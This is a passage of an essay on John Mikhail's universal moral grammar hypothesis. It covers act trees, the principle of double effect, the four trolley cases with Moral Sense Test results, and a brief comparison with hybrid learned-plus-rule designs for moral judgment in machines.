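# Universal moral grammar as a model for rule-based moral intuition in machines

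## The grammar analogy, the trolley cases and two-part designs for moral machines

Universal moral grammar (UMG) is the hypothesis that people share an innate, largely unconscious system of rules and concepts that produces moral judgments. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and cognitive scientist, developed it with others from a short remark by the political philosopher John Rawls, who had compared a person's sense of justice with a speaker's sense of what is grammatical. On this hypothesis, someone who hears of a violent act unconsciously forms a description of who did what to whom, with what intention and with what effects, and then applies rules to that description. The person becomes aware of the verdict but usually not of the rules.

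UMG is a hypothesis in moral psychology, but it also bears on how to build machines that make moral judgments. One design pairs a component that learns quick verdicts from examples with another that holds explicit principles. This design makes most sense if intuition and principle are different kinds of thing, which UMG puts in doubt.

### Grammar in Chomsky's sense

The linguist Noam Chomsky used "grammar" to mean the system of unconscious rules that allows a speaker to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences, including ones she has never met. This differs from the school sense of the word, which is rules of correct usage. English speakers recognise his best-known example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", as well formed, although it means nothing and, as Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) point out in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, nobody had produced it before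 Chomsky did. Comparing it with remembered sentences or asking whether it makes sense would not help a speaker judge it, so she seems to be responding to its structure.

Structure here means the way words group together. In "old men and women", "old" can describe the men alone or both the men and the women. The words and their order are the same in both readings, and only the unpronounced grouping differs. The rules of a grammar assign each sentence of the language such a grouping, which linguists call a structural description.

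Speakers follow such rules without having learned them as rules. In English one can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but nobody shortens "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser and colleagues say that young children never make that mistake, even though nobody teaches them the restriction, and favour the explanation that an inborn principle requires another word after the short form. Chomsky's term "universal grammar" refers to the full set of such inborn principles, which he thinks equip a child to acquire any human language. Languages differ partly because experience fixes some options, or parameters, that the principles leave open. Hauser and colleagues use this account to explain their view, but they think the comparison with morality would work equally well with other versions of Chomsky's approach.

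### Rawls's remark and Mikhail's questions

Rawls compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammaticality in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage that Hauser and colleagues quote at length. A grammarian describing the speaker's sense of grammaticality, he wrote, tries to state principles that sort sentences the way the speaker does, and this requires "theoretical constructions that far outrun the ad hoc precepts" people can recite. He presumed that moral philosophy was in a similar situation. Common-sense precepts may fail to capture a person's sense of justice, much as schoolbook rules fail to capture her English. "Do not kill" is a likely example, since most people who accept it also accept exceptions that it does not mention.

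Taken alone, Rawls's remark is a fairly modest one about what an adequate description of moral judgment would look like. He does not claim in it that people have an inborn moral faculty, although he does doubt that "the more obvious learning principles" could account for our sense of justice. Mikhail, the psychologist Marc Hauser and others went further and turned the analogy into a research programme.

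Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, a one-page conference paper, organised that programme around three questions adapted from Chomsky: what constitutes moral knowledge, how people acquire it, and how they use it when they face an actual case. On the first question, they propose that moral knowledge includes a system of deontic rules, which classify acts as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The rules apply to an act as the person mentally represents it, so a small change of wording can reverse the verdict if it changes the representation. They picture that representation as an act tree, a diagram of the act's parts and their relations. On the second question, they reason that people do not explicitly teach one another principles of which they are unaware, and they propose an innate faculty as the source. That inference has a gap, since a child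 might also learn a rule from examples without anyone stating it.

Hauser and colleagues argue that people need rules to judge acts because there are too many possible acts to remember a verdict for each. Actions combine as words do, in endless ways. Lifting an elbow off the table means little, but lifting it and swinging it on purpose into someone's face means a good deal. They propose that people hold principles with open slots for the agent, the intention, the action, the recipient and the consequence, so that one principle covers indefinitely many cases. Who fills which slot matters, just as "John kisses Mary" differs from "Mary kisses John". People condemn a mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason, but if the son hits his mother, they see a frustrated child.

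This argument shows that people can make moral judgments about cases unlike any they remember. They might do this with grammar-like rules, but they could also judge new cases by their resemblance to earlier ones.

### What people know, what they do and what they say

Chomsky separated competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is how she uses that knowledge when she speaks. A tired speaker may begin a long sentence with a plural subject and end it with a singular verb. Her grammar has not changed, and she would notice the slip in a recording. The moral counterpart is a judgment distorted by some outside factor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a 2008 study in which people condemned dubious behaviour more harshly when they sat at a dirty table. Moral rules presumably don't refer to the state of the table, so a follower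 of UMG would attribute the effect to performance. The encyclopedia article, however, concludes from this and similar findings that moral judgment is to some degree unreliable.

The distinction between competence and performance affects which judgments count as evidence. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail's book on Rawls's analogy, follows Rawls in not treating every actual judgment as a guide to the underlying rules. Any science of a complex system idealises like this, but there is a danger that a theorist will protect the theory by attributing every awkward result to performance. Setting a judgment aside is justified only when there is independent reason to think that some factor distorted it, for instance because people withdraw the judgment once they notice what influenced them. Hauser and colleagues at least draw the distinction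 in a way that evidence could prove wrong. In the stronger of two versions of their view, emotion belongs to performance, and they predict that a person whose emotional circuits had stopped working would behave badly but still judge normally.

A second distinction is between operative and express principles. An operative principle produces a person's judgments, whether or not she can state it. An express principle is one she states to explain or justify them. Every English speaker rejects "Him loves her", but few can state the operative principle behind that judgment. A speaker may also state a principle that has little effect on how she talks, as when she says that a sentence must never end with a preposition and then asks, "Who is the parcel for?"

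Similarly, people often seem unable to explain their moral judgments. In an experiment reported by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), some participants justified one verdict by the number of lives saved and the opposite verdict in another case by a principle such as "killing is wrong", without reconciling the two. Killing occurred in both cases, so that principle cannot by itself explain why the verdicts differed. In three earlier experiments by Mikhail and colleagues, 125 people aged 18 to 60 largely agreed on which acts were permissible but offered widely different principles, and often seemed puzzled by the strength of their own intuitions. These results count against the method of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who traced moral development through the reasons people give. They do not show that the verdicts come from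 an unconscious rule, because people might equally fail to explain a verdict that came from a feeling.

The analogy with language also fails at one point that matters for machines. Linguists who discover a deep rule of English go on talking as before, but Hauser and colleagues allow that a moral principle, once discovered, may enter conscious reasoning and change what people decide. Such interaction between intuition and conscious reasoning may even be common. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe a tug-of-war between intuitive attitudes and principled commitments that moves people towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state of having adjusted one's principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

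### The four trolley cases

Much of the evidence about operative principles comes from a set of imaginary emergencies that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson devised. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, and the intervention will kill one person. Experimenters usually ask whether intervening is morally permissible, not whether it is obligatory or what the respondent would actually do.

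In Switch, the agent can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the agent stands on a bridge over the track next to a heavy man and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. In Loop, the agent can again turn the trolley onto a side track, but this one loops back to the main line before it reaches the five. If the side track were empty, the trolley would still hit the five, but one man is on it, and his body stops the trolley. (In some wordings the collision only slows it, which gives the five time to get away.) Man-in-Front uses the same looping track, but a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley. The man stands in front of the object, and the trolley hits him first.

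| Case | What the agent does | What saves the five | Would the plan work if the one person were absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turns the trolley onto a side track | The trolley leaves the main line | Yes |
| Footbridge | Pushes a man off a bridge | The man's body stops the trolley | No |
| Loop | Turns the trolley onto a track that rejoins the main line | The man's body stops the trolley | No |
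| Man-in-Front | Turns the trolley onto a track that rejoins the main line | A heavy object stops the trolley | Yes |

The last column separates means from side effects. Harm is a means when the agent needs it to reach the goal, as in Footbridge and Loop, and a side effect when the agent foresees it but does not need it. Under the long-standing principle of double effect, harm that would be unacceptable as a means may be permissible as a side effect of a sufficiently greater good. Most people permit the intervention in Switch and reject it in Footbridge, which is consistent with the principle.

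That contrast alone proves little, because Switch and Footbridge differ in other ways. Hauser and colleagues note in their 2007 experiment that the agent in Footbridge also touches the victim and exposes him to a new threat, while the agent in Switch redirects an existing one. Touching the victim is close to what psychologists call personal force, meaning force that the agent's own muscles apply directly to the victim. Loop and Man-in-Front remove both differences. In each case the agent operates a switch, and the same numbers live and die. The two cases differ in whether the man's body or the object stops the trolley.

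Nobody encounters the trolley cases in real life, and they are deliberately artificial. Hauser and colleagues compare them to the sentences linguists invent to study grammar. Respondents have no personal history with the cases, and an experimenter can change one feature at a time. Hauser and colleagues concede that the method examines only a small part of moral psychology.

### Dual-process theory and the hybrid design

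Dual-process theory, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Joshua Greene, offers a different account of why people treat Switch and Footbridge differently. It holds that moral judgment comes from a fast automatic process and a slow controlled one. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes the dispute behind this contrast, between psychologists who put conscious, effortful reasoning at the centre of morality and later critics who put rapid, unconscious intuition there. Greene gives both a role. As Hauser and colleagues summarise his view, emotion operates in more personal situations and favours deontological judgments, which treat certain acts as wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Reasoning operates in impersonal situations and favours utilitarian judgments, which go by the balance of good and bad results. On this account, people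 are repelled by the thought of pushing a man off a bridge but can count lives when they only have to imagine turning a switch. If the two processes disagree, some further mechanism has to resolve the conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mixed model of this general kind, with room for both intuition and deliberate reasoning, as probably the dominant view in the field.

A hybrid design applies the same division to software. Engineers train one component on many cases labelled with human verdicts, so that it can judge a new case quickly without using any rule they wrote. They write the second component as a set of explicit principles that can check the first verdict and, if the two conflict, override it or refer the case to a person. If the learned component approved a plan because it resembled many acceptable ones, but the rule component banned using someone's death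 as a means, the system would have to establish whether the plan needed the death and block it if so. The design is attractive because examples cover situations for which no one thought to write a rule, and people can inspect the written rules. It only partly resembles dual-process theory, because Greene associates the slow process with weighing outcomes, whereas an engineer can put prohibitions in the rule component as easily as a formula for counting lives.

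Hauser and colleagues divide the mind differently. They argue that before anyone can feel horror at an act or reason about it, the mind must already have worked out, unconsciously, who caused what and whether they did it on purpose. In the weaker version of their view, this analysis feeds emotion and reasoning, which then produce the verdict. A dual-process theorist could accept that. In the stronger version, the analysis itself produces the verdict through operative principles, and emotion and deliberation come afterwards. If the stronger version is right, fast intuition has its own principles, which might include the distinction between means and side effects that an engineer would be tempted to write into a separate rule component. A system that learned to reproduce human verdicts accurately might have to acquire those principles too, or something that mimics them. It is then unclear what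 the separate rule component would still need to do.

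## How Mikhail's model turns a described act into a verdict

Mikhail has tried to specify how an unconscious analysis of an act could produce a verdict on its own. He outlined the main steps in a journal article, *Universal moral grammar* (2007), and developed them into a formal model in a book chapter, *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (2011). The model starts with a verbal description of what someone did, builds an act tree from it, and applies rules adapted from criminal law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as injuring someone. It then classifies the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

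### The argument for moral grammar

Mikhail's case for thinking that people have such a system in their heads runs roughly as follows:

1. People can judge indefinitely many acts that they have never come across before.
2. The wording of a case does not contain the properties that decide the verdict.
3. The mind must therefore add those properties, and it can do this for indefinitely many cases only if it works by rule.

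Hauser and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing out that actions combine as freely as words do. The second premise is less obvious because it is easy to miss what a trolley story leaves out. The reader learns where the trolley is heading, who is on which track and what the agent does. The reader usually isn't told what the agent intends, which events are means and which are side effects, or whether anyone has committed battery, the legal term for harmful or offensive contact without consent.

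The reader cannot get these properties from the vocabulary either. In slides for a 2017 talk at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail quotes a participant who was amazed at being unwilling to throw a person and yet willing to "throw a switch to kill a person". The participant uses the same verb for both acts. A crude rule against throwing people would separate those two acts, but it would not separate Loop from Man-in-Front, because the agent throws a switch in both. The descriptions of these two cases need differ only in a few words about a heavy object behind the man, and a heavy object behind somebody has no moral significance in itself.

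The third step claims that readers add information about causes and intentions that the text leaves out, and that they do so by rule. The first claim is hard to deny and much better supported than the second. It is also a problem for the view that people judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Loop's wording is closer to Man-in-Front's than to Footbridge's, so if people group Loop with Footbridge, they must be comparing something other than words. But this doesn't show that the mind adds the information by rule, still less by rules that serve only moral judgment. Readers of detective novels also work out who caused what and why, and nobody attributes that to a special grammar. *Universal moral grammar* describes the system as only "possibly domain-specific".

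Mikhail divides the rules into conversion rules, which turn the wording of a case into a structural description of the act, and deontic rules, which turn that description into a verdict. To find the rules, he uses what he calls a Socratic method. He asks people for their intuitions about carefully chosen cases, many adapted from criminal law, torts, contracts and agency, and then looks for a set of rules from which those intuitions follow. A set that succeeds is descriptively adequate, in Chomsky's phrase. The standard is demanding in that each rule must be explicit enough for someone with no moral sense to apply it.

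### Acts that generate other acts

An act tree needs a theory of how one act relates to another. Suppose that a woman moves her hand once, ringing a bell and waking a baby. Philosophers disagree about how many acts she has performed. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that every complex act is identical to a bodily movement, so she has performed a single act, the movement of her hand, which can be described in several ways. The philosopher Alvin Goldman finds Moore's defence of this view unconvincing in *Action and Crime*. He counts moving the hand, ringing the bell and waking the baby as distinct acts.

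Goldman calls the relation between them level-generation. Roughly, one act level-generates another when the agent does the second by doing the first. More exactly, the two must be distinct acts of the same agent, and the first act and the circumstances must together guarantee that she also performs the second, though neither would be enough alone. If she had not moved her hand, she would not have rung the bell, and if the bell had been broken, she would have moved her hand without ringing it.

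The circumstances need not be causal. A cyclist who puts out an arm signals a turn because a convention gives the gesture this meaning. Similarly, touching someone counts as battery if the contact is harmful or offensive and the person has not consented. The lack of consent is a circumstance in which the touching counts as another type of act, not a further effect of the touching.

Mikhail adds the agent's state of mind. One act K-generates another if the agent does the second by doing the first and knows that she will. It I-generates the other if she does the second by doing the first and intends the second, either as her end or as a means to her end. When a man mows his lawn early on Sunday, his mowing K-generates both shortening the grass and angering his neighbour, but it I-generates only shortening the grass. When an agent knows all the consequences, as in the trolley cases, any act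 that is I-generated is also K-generated. Her side effects are the acts that are K-generated but not I-generated.

In an act tree, the I-generated acts form the main line, which leads up from the agent's first movement to her goal. Acts that she merely K-generates go on branches. Mikhail also gives each act a time. In his slides, throwing the switch happens at t(0), turning the train at t(+n), and so on, where letters such as n stand for unspecified intervals. This differs a little from Goldman's scheme, in which turning the train is not a later act than throwing the switch. Mikhail dates each act by when its effect occurs, so the tree records the order of events as well as the relations between them.

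The model probably does not depend on Goldman being right about how many acts there are. Someone who thinks the woman performed a single act could say that she intended it under one description and not under another. That person would then draw the same tree and treat its entries as descriptions of the one act.

### From the wording to the tree

A version of Loop might read like this. A trolley is about to kill five men on the main line. A woman is standing by a switch that can turn it onto a side track, which rejoins the main line before reaching the five. A man is on the side track. If the trolley hits him, he will die, but it will stop and the five will live. The woman throws the switch.

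The conversion rules build a tree from these sentences in five steps.

**Temporal structure.** The reader puts the events in the order they happened, which may differ from their order in the text. Here the story opens with the death of the five, which would have come near the end, and ends with the throwing of the switch, which happens first. Tense and words such as "before" help the reader sort the events.

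**Causal structure.** Many verbs describe both a cause and an effect. To kill someone is to cause him to die, and to turn a trolley is to cause it to change direction. The reader separates each cause from its effect, then links that effect to the next cause. In the resulting chain, the agent moves the switch, the switch turns the trolley, the trolley hits the man, and the collision stops the trolley before it can reach the five. The reader supplies some of the links from general knowledge. For example, she has to assume that the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley, because this is not stated in the story.

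**Moral structure.** The reader now marks effects as good or bad. For the trolley cases, she needs only two principles, that a person's death is bad and that preventing a bad effect is good. The second is a rule of logic rather than another value, and it lets her mark the rescue as good even though the story contains no praise for it.

**Intentional structure.** Unless there is evidence otherwise, the reader presumes that an agent intends good effects and would avoid bad ones. The woman's end must therefore be to save the five. The reader then works back from that end along the causal chain and treats whatever the rescue depends on as a means. If the story had added that the man on the side track was the woman's enemy and that she had been waiting for such a chance, the same trolley movements would give a different tree, with his death at the top.

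**Deontic structure.** Last, the reader identifies acts that the law would recognise as wrongs and where each one occurs in the sequence of acts. The collision is a harmful contact. The story leaves out whether the man agreed to it, but the reader infers that he would not agree to be killed, so causing the collision is also battery. Because the collision kills him, the woman also commits homicide.

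The fourth step depends on the third, so the reader must know which effects are good and bad before she can tell what the agent intended. On Mikhail's account, some evaluation therefore comes early, as part of working out what happened, instead of after all the facts are established. It needs only very basic values, such as that death is bad, which people don't dispute when they disagree about the trolley cases.

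### The deontic rules

The three possible verdicts are not independent of one another. Suppose that "forbidden" is the only primitive term. Then for any act A:

- A is permissible if and only if A is not forbidden.
- A is obligatory if and only if not doing A is forbidden.

Stating which acts and omissions are forbidden also settles which are permissible and which are obligatory. A duty to rescue a drowning child, for instance, is a prohibition on leaving the child in the water. Provided that the rules never forbid both an act and its omission, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so the verdict that someone may throw the switch does not settle whether she must. A theorist could instead take "permissible" or "obligatory" as the primitive.

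Mikhail's rules also include a principle of natural liberty, which permits whatever the rules do not forbid. This principle makes the system complete, because it gives a verdict on acts that no other rule covers, such as whistling or peeling an orange. The first equivalence does not do this, since it only connects two words.

The rules that matter most in the trolley cases are these.

**The prohibition of intentional battery.** It is forbidden to cause harmful or offensive contact with another person, purposely or knowingly, without that person's consent.

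**The prohibition of homicide.** A person commits homicide if she causes the death of another person. This definition covers accidents as well as murder, because it depends only on what she causes. The prohibition applies only when she causes the death purposely or knowingly.

**The principle of double effect.** An act that would otherwise be forbidden, and that has both good and bad effects, is permissible if:

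1. the agent does not intend the forbidden act, such as battery, either as her end or as a means;
2. she intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones;
3. the good effects outweigh the bad effects;
4. no morally preferable alternative is available.

Because the two prohibitions cover acts done "knowingly", an agent who foresees that the trolley will hit someone violates the prohibition of battery even if she does not want this to happen. All four trolley cases, including Switch, are therefore initially forbidden. The principle of double effect then serves as a defence, much as a defendant may admit breaking into a mountain hut but argue that he would otherwise have frozen to death. Mikhail notes that jurists would class the trolley cases as cases of necessity, and that his principle is narrower than the traditional necessity defence. If any of the four conditions fails and no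 other justification applies, the original prohibition stands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an assailant in self-defence provided that he does not intend the assailant's death. Aquinas meant people to reason with the principle, whereas Mikhail proposes that ordinary people apply something similar without knowing it, whether or not the principle is a good one.

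Condition 3 requires a comparison of effects. In the trolley cases the agent prevents five deaths and causes one, so the comparison only requires counting. If the agent instead turned the trolley away from one man and towards five, the deaths would still be side effects, but the act would fail condition 3 and be forbidden. Counting is not enough when the effects are of different kinds. A model that covered someone who wrecks a valuable train to save a man's life would need a ranking of deaths, injuries and damage to property, and it is unclear how some pairs should be ranked.

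Condition 4 could require that there be no less harmful way to save the five, such as a brake that would stop the trolley without hurting anyone. It could also require that no other option, including doing nothing, be morally better. The second reading is close to circular, since whether doing nothing is better is roughly what the reader was trying to decide. The derivations below use the first reading. Condition 4 holds in all four cases because none of them has a brake or other harmless alternative.

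### Loop and Man-in-Front

The act tree for Loop, read from the bottom upwards, looks like this:

```
END     preventing the trolley from killing the five (t3)
          |
MEANS   committing battery (t2)
          |
MEANS   causing the trolley to hit the man (t2) ---> SIDE EFFECT:
          |                                          committing homicide
MEANS   turning the trolley onto the loop (t1)
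          |
MEANS   throwing the switch (t0)
```

When the agent throws the switch, the trolley turns onto a track that leads back towards the five, so they are safe only if it hits the man. Causing that collision is therefore a means of saving them, and it is battery because he has not consented to it. The agent knows that the collision will happen, so the prohibition of battery applies and the act is forbidden unless the principle of double effect excuses it. Condition 3 holds because five lives outweigh one, and condition 4 also holds, but condition 1 fails because the battery is on the main line. The verdict is that throwing the switch in Loop is forbidden.

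The man's death is on a branch rather than the main line because the agent needs only his body to stop the trolley. If he somehow survived the collision, the five would be just as safe. This is an old difficulty for the principle of double effect. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley could claim that she intended only to use his body as an obstacle and regarded his death as a regrettable side effect. If the principle covered only homicide, this excuse would succeed. Mikhail's model avoids the difficulty by including battery as well, since the agent cannot claim that she did not need the trolley to hit him.

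One could still object that the agent needs the contact but does not need it to be without consent, since the trolley would have stopped in the same way if the man had volunteered. She could therefore claim that she planned the contact but not the battery. The model has to treat the two as belonging together, because the lack of consent is a circumstance of the contact, whereas the death is a further event that the contact causes. This distinction seems reasonable, and criminal law makes a similar one. A thief needs the money and not the owner's refusal to part with it, but he still intends to steal. The distinction is nevertheless an assumption of the model and does not follow from the causal chain.

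In Man-in-Front, a heavy object stands behind the man on the loop. The tree changes accordingly:

```
END     preventing the trolley from killing the five (t4)
          |
MEANS   causing the trolley to hit the object (t3)
          |
MEANS   turning the trolley onto the loop (t1) ---> SIDE EFFECTS:
          |                                         causing the trolley
          |                                           to hit the man (t2)
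          |                                         committing battery (t2)
          |                                         committing homicide
          |
MEANS   throwing the switch (t0)
```

The first part of the derivation is the same. The agent knows that the trolley will hit the man without his consent, so she commits battery, and the act is forbidden unless she has a defence. Here the rescue depends on the trolley hitting the object. If the man were not there, the trolley would still hit the object and the five would live. The reader presumes that the agent would avoid bad effects if she could, and her plan doesn't require this one, so the collision with the man, the battery and the homicide all go on the branch. Condition 1 therefore holds, and condition 2 holds because she intends the rescue and not the harm. Conditions 3 and 4 hold as in Loop. The principle of double effect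 applies, and throwing the switch in Man-in-Front is permissible.

The trolley hits the man at t2, before it hits the object at t3 and before the five are out of danger. A simpler rule against any harm that comes before the good result would therefore forbid both acts. So would a rule against knowingly causing a death. A rule that only counted lives would permit both. Mikhail's rules distinguish the two cases by the man's role in the agent's plan.

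The derivation depends on how the reader imagines the scene. If she thinks the man's body would stop the trolley before it reached the object, then the object is only a backup that would have worked if he had been absent. It is then harder to say whether the collision with him is a means, because it saves the five but the object would have saved them without it. The model gives a verdict on the tree that the reader builds, which may not be the one the experimenter had in mind, so experimenters who use the case have to word it so that readers take the object to be what stops the trolley.

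### Switch and Footbridge

Mikhail's slides contain trees for the two more familiar cases. In Switch, the main line runs from throwing the switch to turning the train to saving the five. He assigns the same time, t(+n), to turning the train and saving the five, because the five are safe as soon as the train leaves their track. The battery, the homicide and the train's collision with the one man come later and are on a branch. As in Man-in-Front, all four conditions hold, and the act is permissible.

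In Footbridge the agent commits battery three times. He touches the man just before t(0), throws him off the bridge at t(0) and causes the train to hit him at t(+n), all without his consent. All three batteries are on the main line, so condition 1 fails and the act is forbidden. Loop involves no touching or throwing, but the agent still causes the train to hit the man, and one battery on the main line is enough for condition 1 to fail.

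| Case | Where battery falls | Where homicide falls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Branch | Branch | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Main line, three times | Branch | Forbidden |
| Loop | Main line, once | Branch | Forbidden |
| Man-in-Front | Branch | Branch | Permissible |

Homicide falls on a branch in every case, so if it were the only thing prohibited, the principle of double effect would permit all four acts, including Footbridge. The differences between the verdicts come entirely from battery, which is a much less serious crime than murder. A sceptic will find this implausible, because people who are asked why it is wrong to push the man usually mention killing, and hardly anyone would mention unconsented contact. Mikhail can answer that an operative principle need not be one that people would think to state, and that the model should be judged by whether its verdicts match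 theirs. In experiments, the match is less clear in Loop than in Footbridge.

### Three levels of explanation

Mikhail takes his idea of what a theory of moral judgment should explain from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr held that any information-processing system can be understood at three levels. The first, computational theory, specifies what the system computes and why. The second, representation and algorithm, specifies how the system stores its information and the procedure it follows. The third, hardware implementation, specifies the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A pocket calculator and a child counting on her fingers both add, so arithmetic describes both at the first level, although they have little in common at the other two.

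UMG is mainly a theory at Marr's top level. The University of Pennsylvania Law School slides quote Marr's warning about the two lower levels. He urges caution in using findings about neurons to infer which algorithms and representations a system uses, particularly before anyone has a clear idea of what information it needs to represent. At the top level, the five steps from wording to tree state what depends on what and don't specify an algorithm. A reader could guess the agent's intention first and revise her view of the causes afterwards, and the theory would still describe her correctly if she ended up with the same tree and verdict.

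Mikhail criticises Greene on this ground, because Greene's dual-process theory traces the rejection of Footbridge to emotion. In *Moral Cognition and Computational Theory* (2007), Mikhail argues that Greene's account cannot explain even simple counterexamples, and that casebooks of torts and criminal law contain countless others. He also thinks that the brain studies show less than Greene claims. "Few would doubt or deny" that people react emotionally to some violations, but, as Hauser and colleagues argue, people have to recognise a violation before they can react to it. A theory that people recoil from certain acts therefore has to specify which acts, and that is a claim at Marr's top level, as Mikhail's is. But a dual-process theorist could make such a claim too, for example by proposing that people respond to personal force, which is present in Footbridge and absent in the other three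 cases. The disagreement would then be about which features of an act matter, and experiments can test that.

Focusing on the top level also leaves open whether people reach their verdicts by applying the rules. A theory at that level describes only which verdicts go with which descriptions, and a quite different process might produce the same verdicts.

### What the model assumes and leaves out

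The derivations depend on several simplifications. They assume that the agent knows everything the story tells the reader, so she knowingly brings about every consequence in it. They allow her only two options, to act or to do nothing. They also assume that everyone involved is a stranger to her, and they allow only three verdicts, so an act can't be judged only slightly wrong. Mikhail's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the model as a provisional description of what a mature person knows about morality. The trolley cases involve only a small part of that knowledge.

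Probability is absent from these derivations. The trolley is certain to hit the man, and hitting him or the object is certain to save the five. Real decisions are rarely like this, and elsewhere in the book Mikhail draws on a calculus of risk devised by Henry Terry, an American lawyer of the early twentieth century. Terry thought that whether a risk is reasonable depends on five things:

- how likely the conduct is to cause the harm;
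- how valuable the thing endangered is;
- how valuable the goal is;
- how likely the conduct is to achieve the goal;
- how likely it is that the goal would be missed without the risk.

A simple way to combine them is to multiply the first two, multiply the last three, and compare the results. Suppose that turning the trolley in Switch would certainly kill the one man but had only an even chance of saving the five, who would otherwise certainly die. The expected loss would be one life and the expected gain two and a half, so the risk would count as reasonable. If every probability is set to one, the comparison is five lives against one, as in condition 3. The calculus does not replace condition 1, because without that condition it would also permit Footbridge.

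The model also leaves out relationships between people. Most people would see a difference between a stranger who turns the trolley towards a child and a father who turns it towards his own son, but the rules for battery and homicide treat the two alike. If the agent had promised the man on the side track that no trolley would come that way, the act tree would stay the same, and the model has no rule about broken promises. It doesn't address questions of fairness either, such as whether the five should have drawn lots or whether the one man has already taken more than his share of the risks.

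Mikhail could add rules for these matters, and contract law and the law on parental duties are obvious places to look. But he would also have to settle which rule prevails when two conflict. The principle of double effect settles conflicts between the rule against battery and saving lives, but it does not help when a promise to one person conflicts with a duty to another and nobody is physically harmed.

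## What controlled trolley variants show about intention and causation

Under Mikhail's model, throwing the switch is forbidden in Loop but permitted in Man-in-Front. Experimenters can test the model by asking ordinary people about both cases. If people's verdicts differ in the same way, they are probably responding to whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

Mikhail and colleagues reported the earliest tests in their 1998 conference paper. In three experiments, men and women gave similar verdicts, and the verdicts fitted the act trees. When the experimenters changed a few words in a story so that a different tree applied, people's intuitions shifted too. But the paper gives no percentages for individual cases, so readers can't tell whether a prediction held for nearly everyone or for a slim majority.

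Mikhail later published figures for Loop and Man-in-Front, which Feltz and May (2017) quote in their meta-analysis, *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*. In Loop, 48% of participants judged the act permissible, compared with 62% in Man-in-Front. The difference is in the predicted direction, but if every participant's judgment had matched the model's prediction, the figures would have been 0% and 100%.

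### The four cases on the Moral Sense Test

The largest early study used a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test. Between September 2003 and January 2004, Hauser and colleagues collected answers from some 5,000 people in 120 countries, most of them English-speaking. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control story and said whether the act in each was morally permissible. The control story, which offered a way to save everyone without harming anyone, checked whether people were paying attention. Hauser and colleagues dropped the 2.7% who failed this check and six people who answered a dilemma in under four seconds. They compared only each person's first answer, so that no earlier story could influence it.

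| Case | Judged permissible | Verdict of Mikhail's model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | Permissible |
| Footbridge | 11% | Forbidden |
| Loop | 56% | Forbidden |
| Man-in-Front | 72% | Permissible |

The first two rows come from 2,646 people and the last two from 2,612. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the first is much larger. Hauser and colleagues measure the size of each difference with a statistic called *w*, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.5 large. It is 0.78 for Switch and Footbridge and 0.17 for Loop and Man-in-Front. Squaring *w* gives the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the case they read, about 61% for the first pair and 3% for the second.

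The second pair is nevertheless the better test, because its two stories are so similar. In both, a heavy object on the side track will slow the train. In Loop the object is a man, and in Man-in-Front a man is standing in front of it. The stories also differ in that the train driver faints only in Man-in-Front, which probably doesn't matter. It might matter more that the Loop text calls the victim a "heavy object" before revealing that he is a man, because some readers may have disliked that description rather than the agent's plan.

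Hauser and colleagues argue that the result counts against the view that people react only to whether an act is personal. Throwing a switch is equally impersonal in both stories, so on that view the two percentages should have matched. They do not conclude that emotion is irrelevant, since people who notice the difference in the man's role may also feel worse about using him to stop a train.

Different people judged the two cases, so the percentages give only a range for how many people draw the distinction. If 72% permit Man-in-Front and 44% reject Loop, then between 16% and 44% must do both, which is the pair of verdicts the model assigns. The rest permit both acts, reject both, or permit Loop and reject Man-in-Front.

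A follow-up suggests that the true figure is near the lower limit. Hauser and colleagues wrote to people who had judged only one of the two cases and had given the answer that the principle of double effect predicts for it. On average 20 weeks after the first judgment, 207 of them judged the other case, and 33% gave the predicted answer to that one too. This group was more likely than average to draw the distinction because it excluded everyone who had already given an unpredicted answer. If equal numbers had first read each case, and everyone contacted was equally likely to reply, 33% of this group corresponds to about 19% of the whole sample.

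When people met both cases in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues presume that the stories looked so alike that people gave the second the same answer as the first. That is plausible, but the comparison with grammar works less well here, because "Him loves her" sounds no better next to "He loves her". Moral intuitions about Loop seem to be weaker than grammatical ones, or people may be more willing to give them up for consistency.

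Hauser and colleagues also looked for groups in which the distinction was missing. They divided the sample by age, gender, religion, education and exposure to moral philosophy, and found a difference between Loop and Man-in-Front in all 11 groups large enough for a reliable test. They had too few respondents outside the United States to compare countries on this pair. People who had studied moral philosophy were not significantly more likely to judge the two cases differently. One might expect them to be if the distinction came from conscious reasoning, since philosophers have written so much about it. However, this comparison had to use people who judged both cases, and so few of them judged them differently that it could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

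### The gap between judgment and justification

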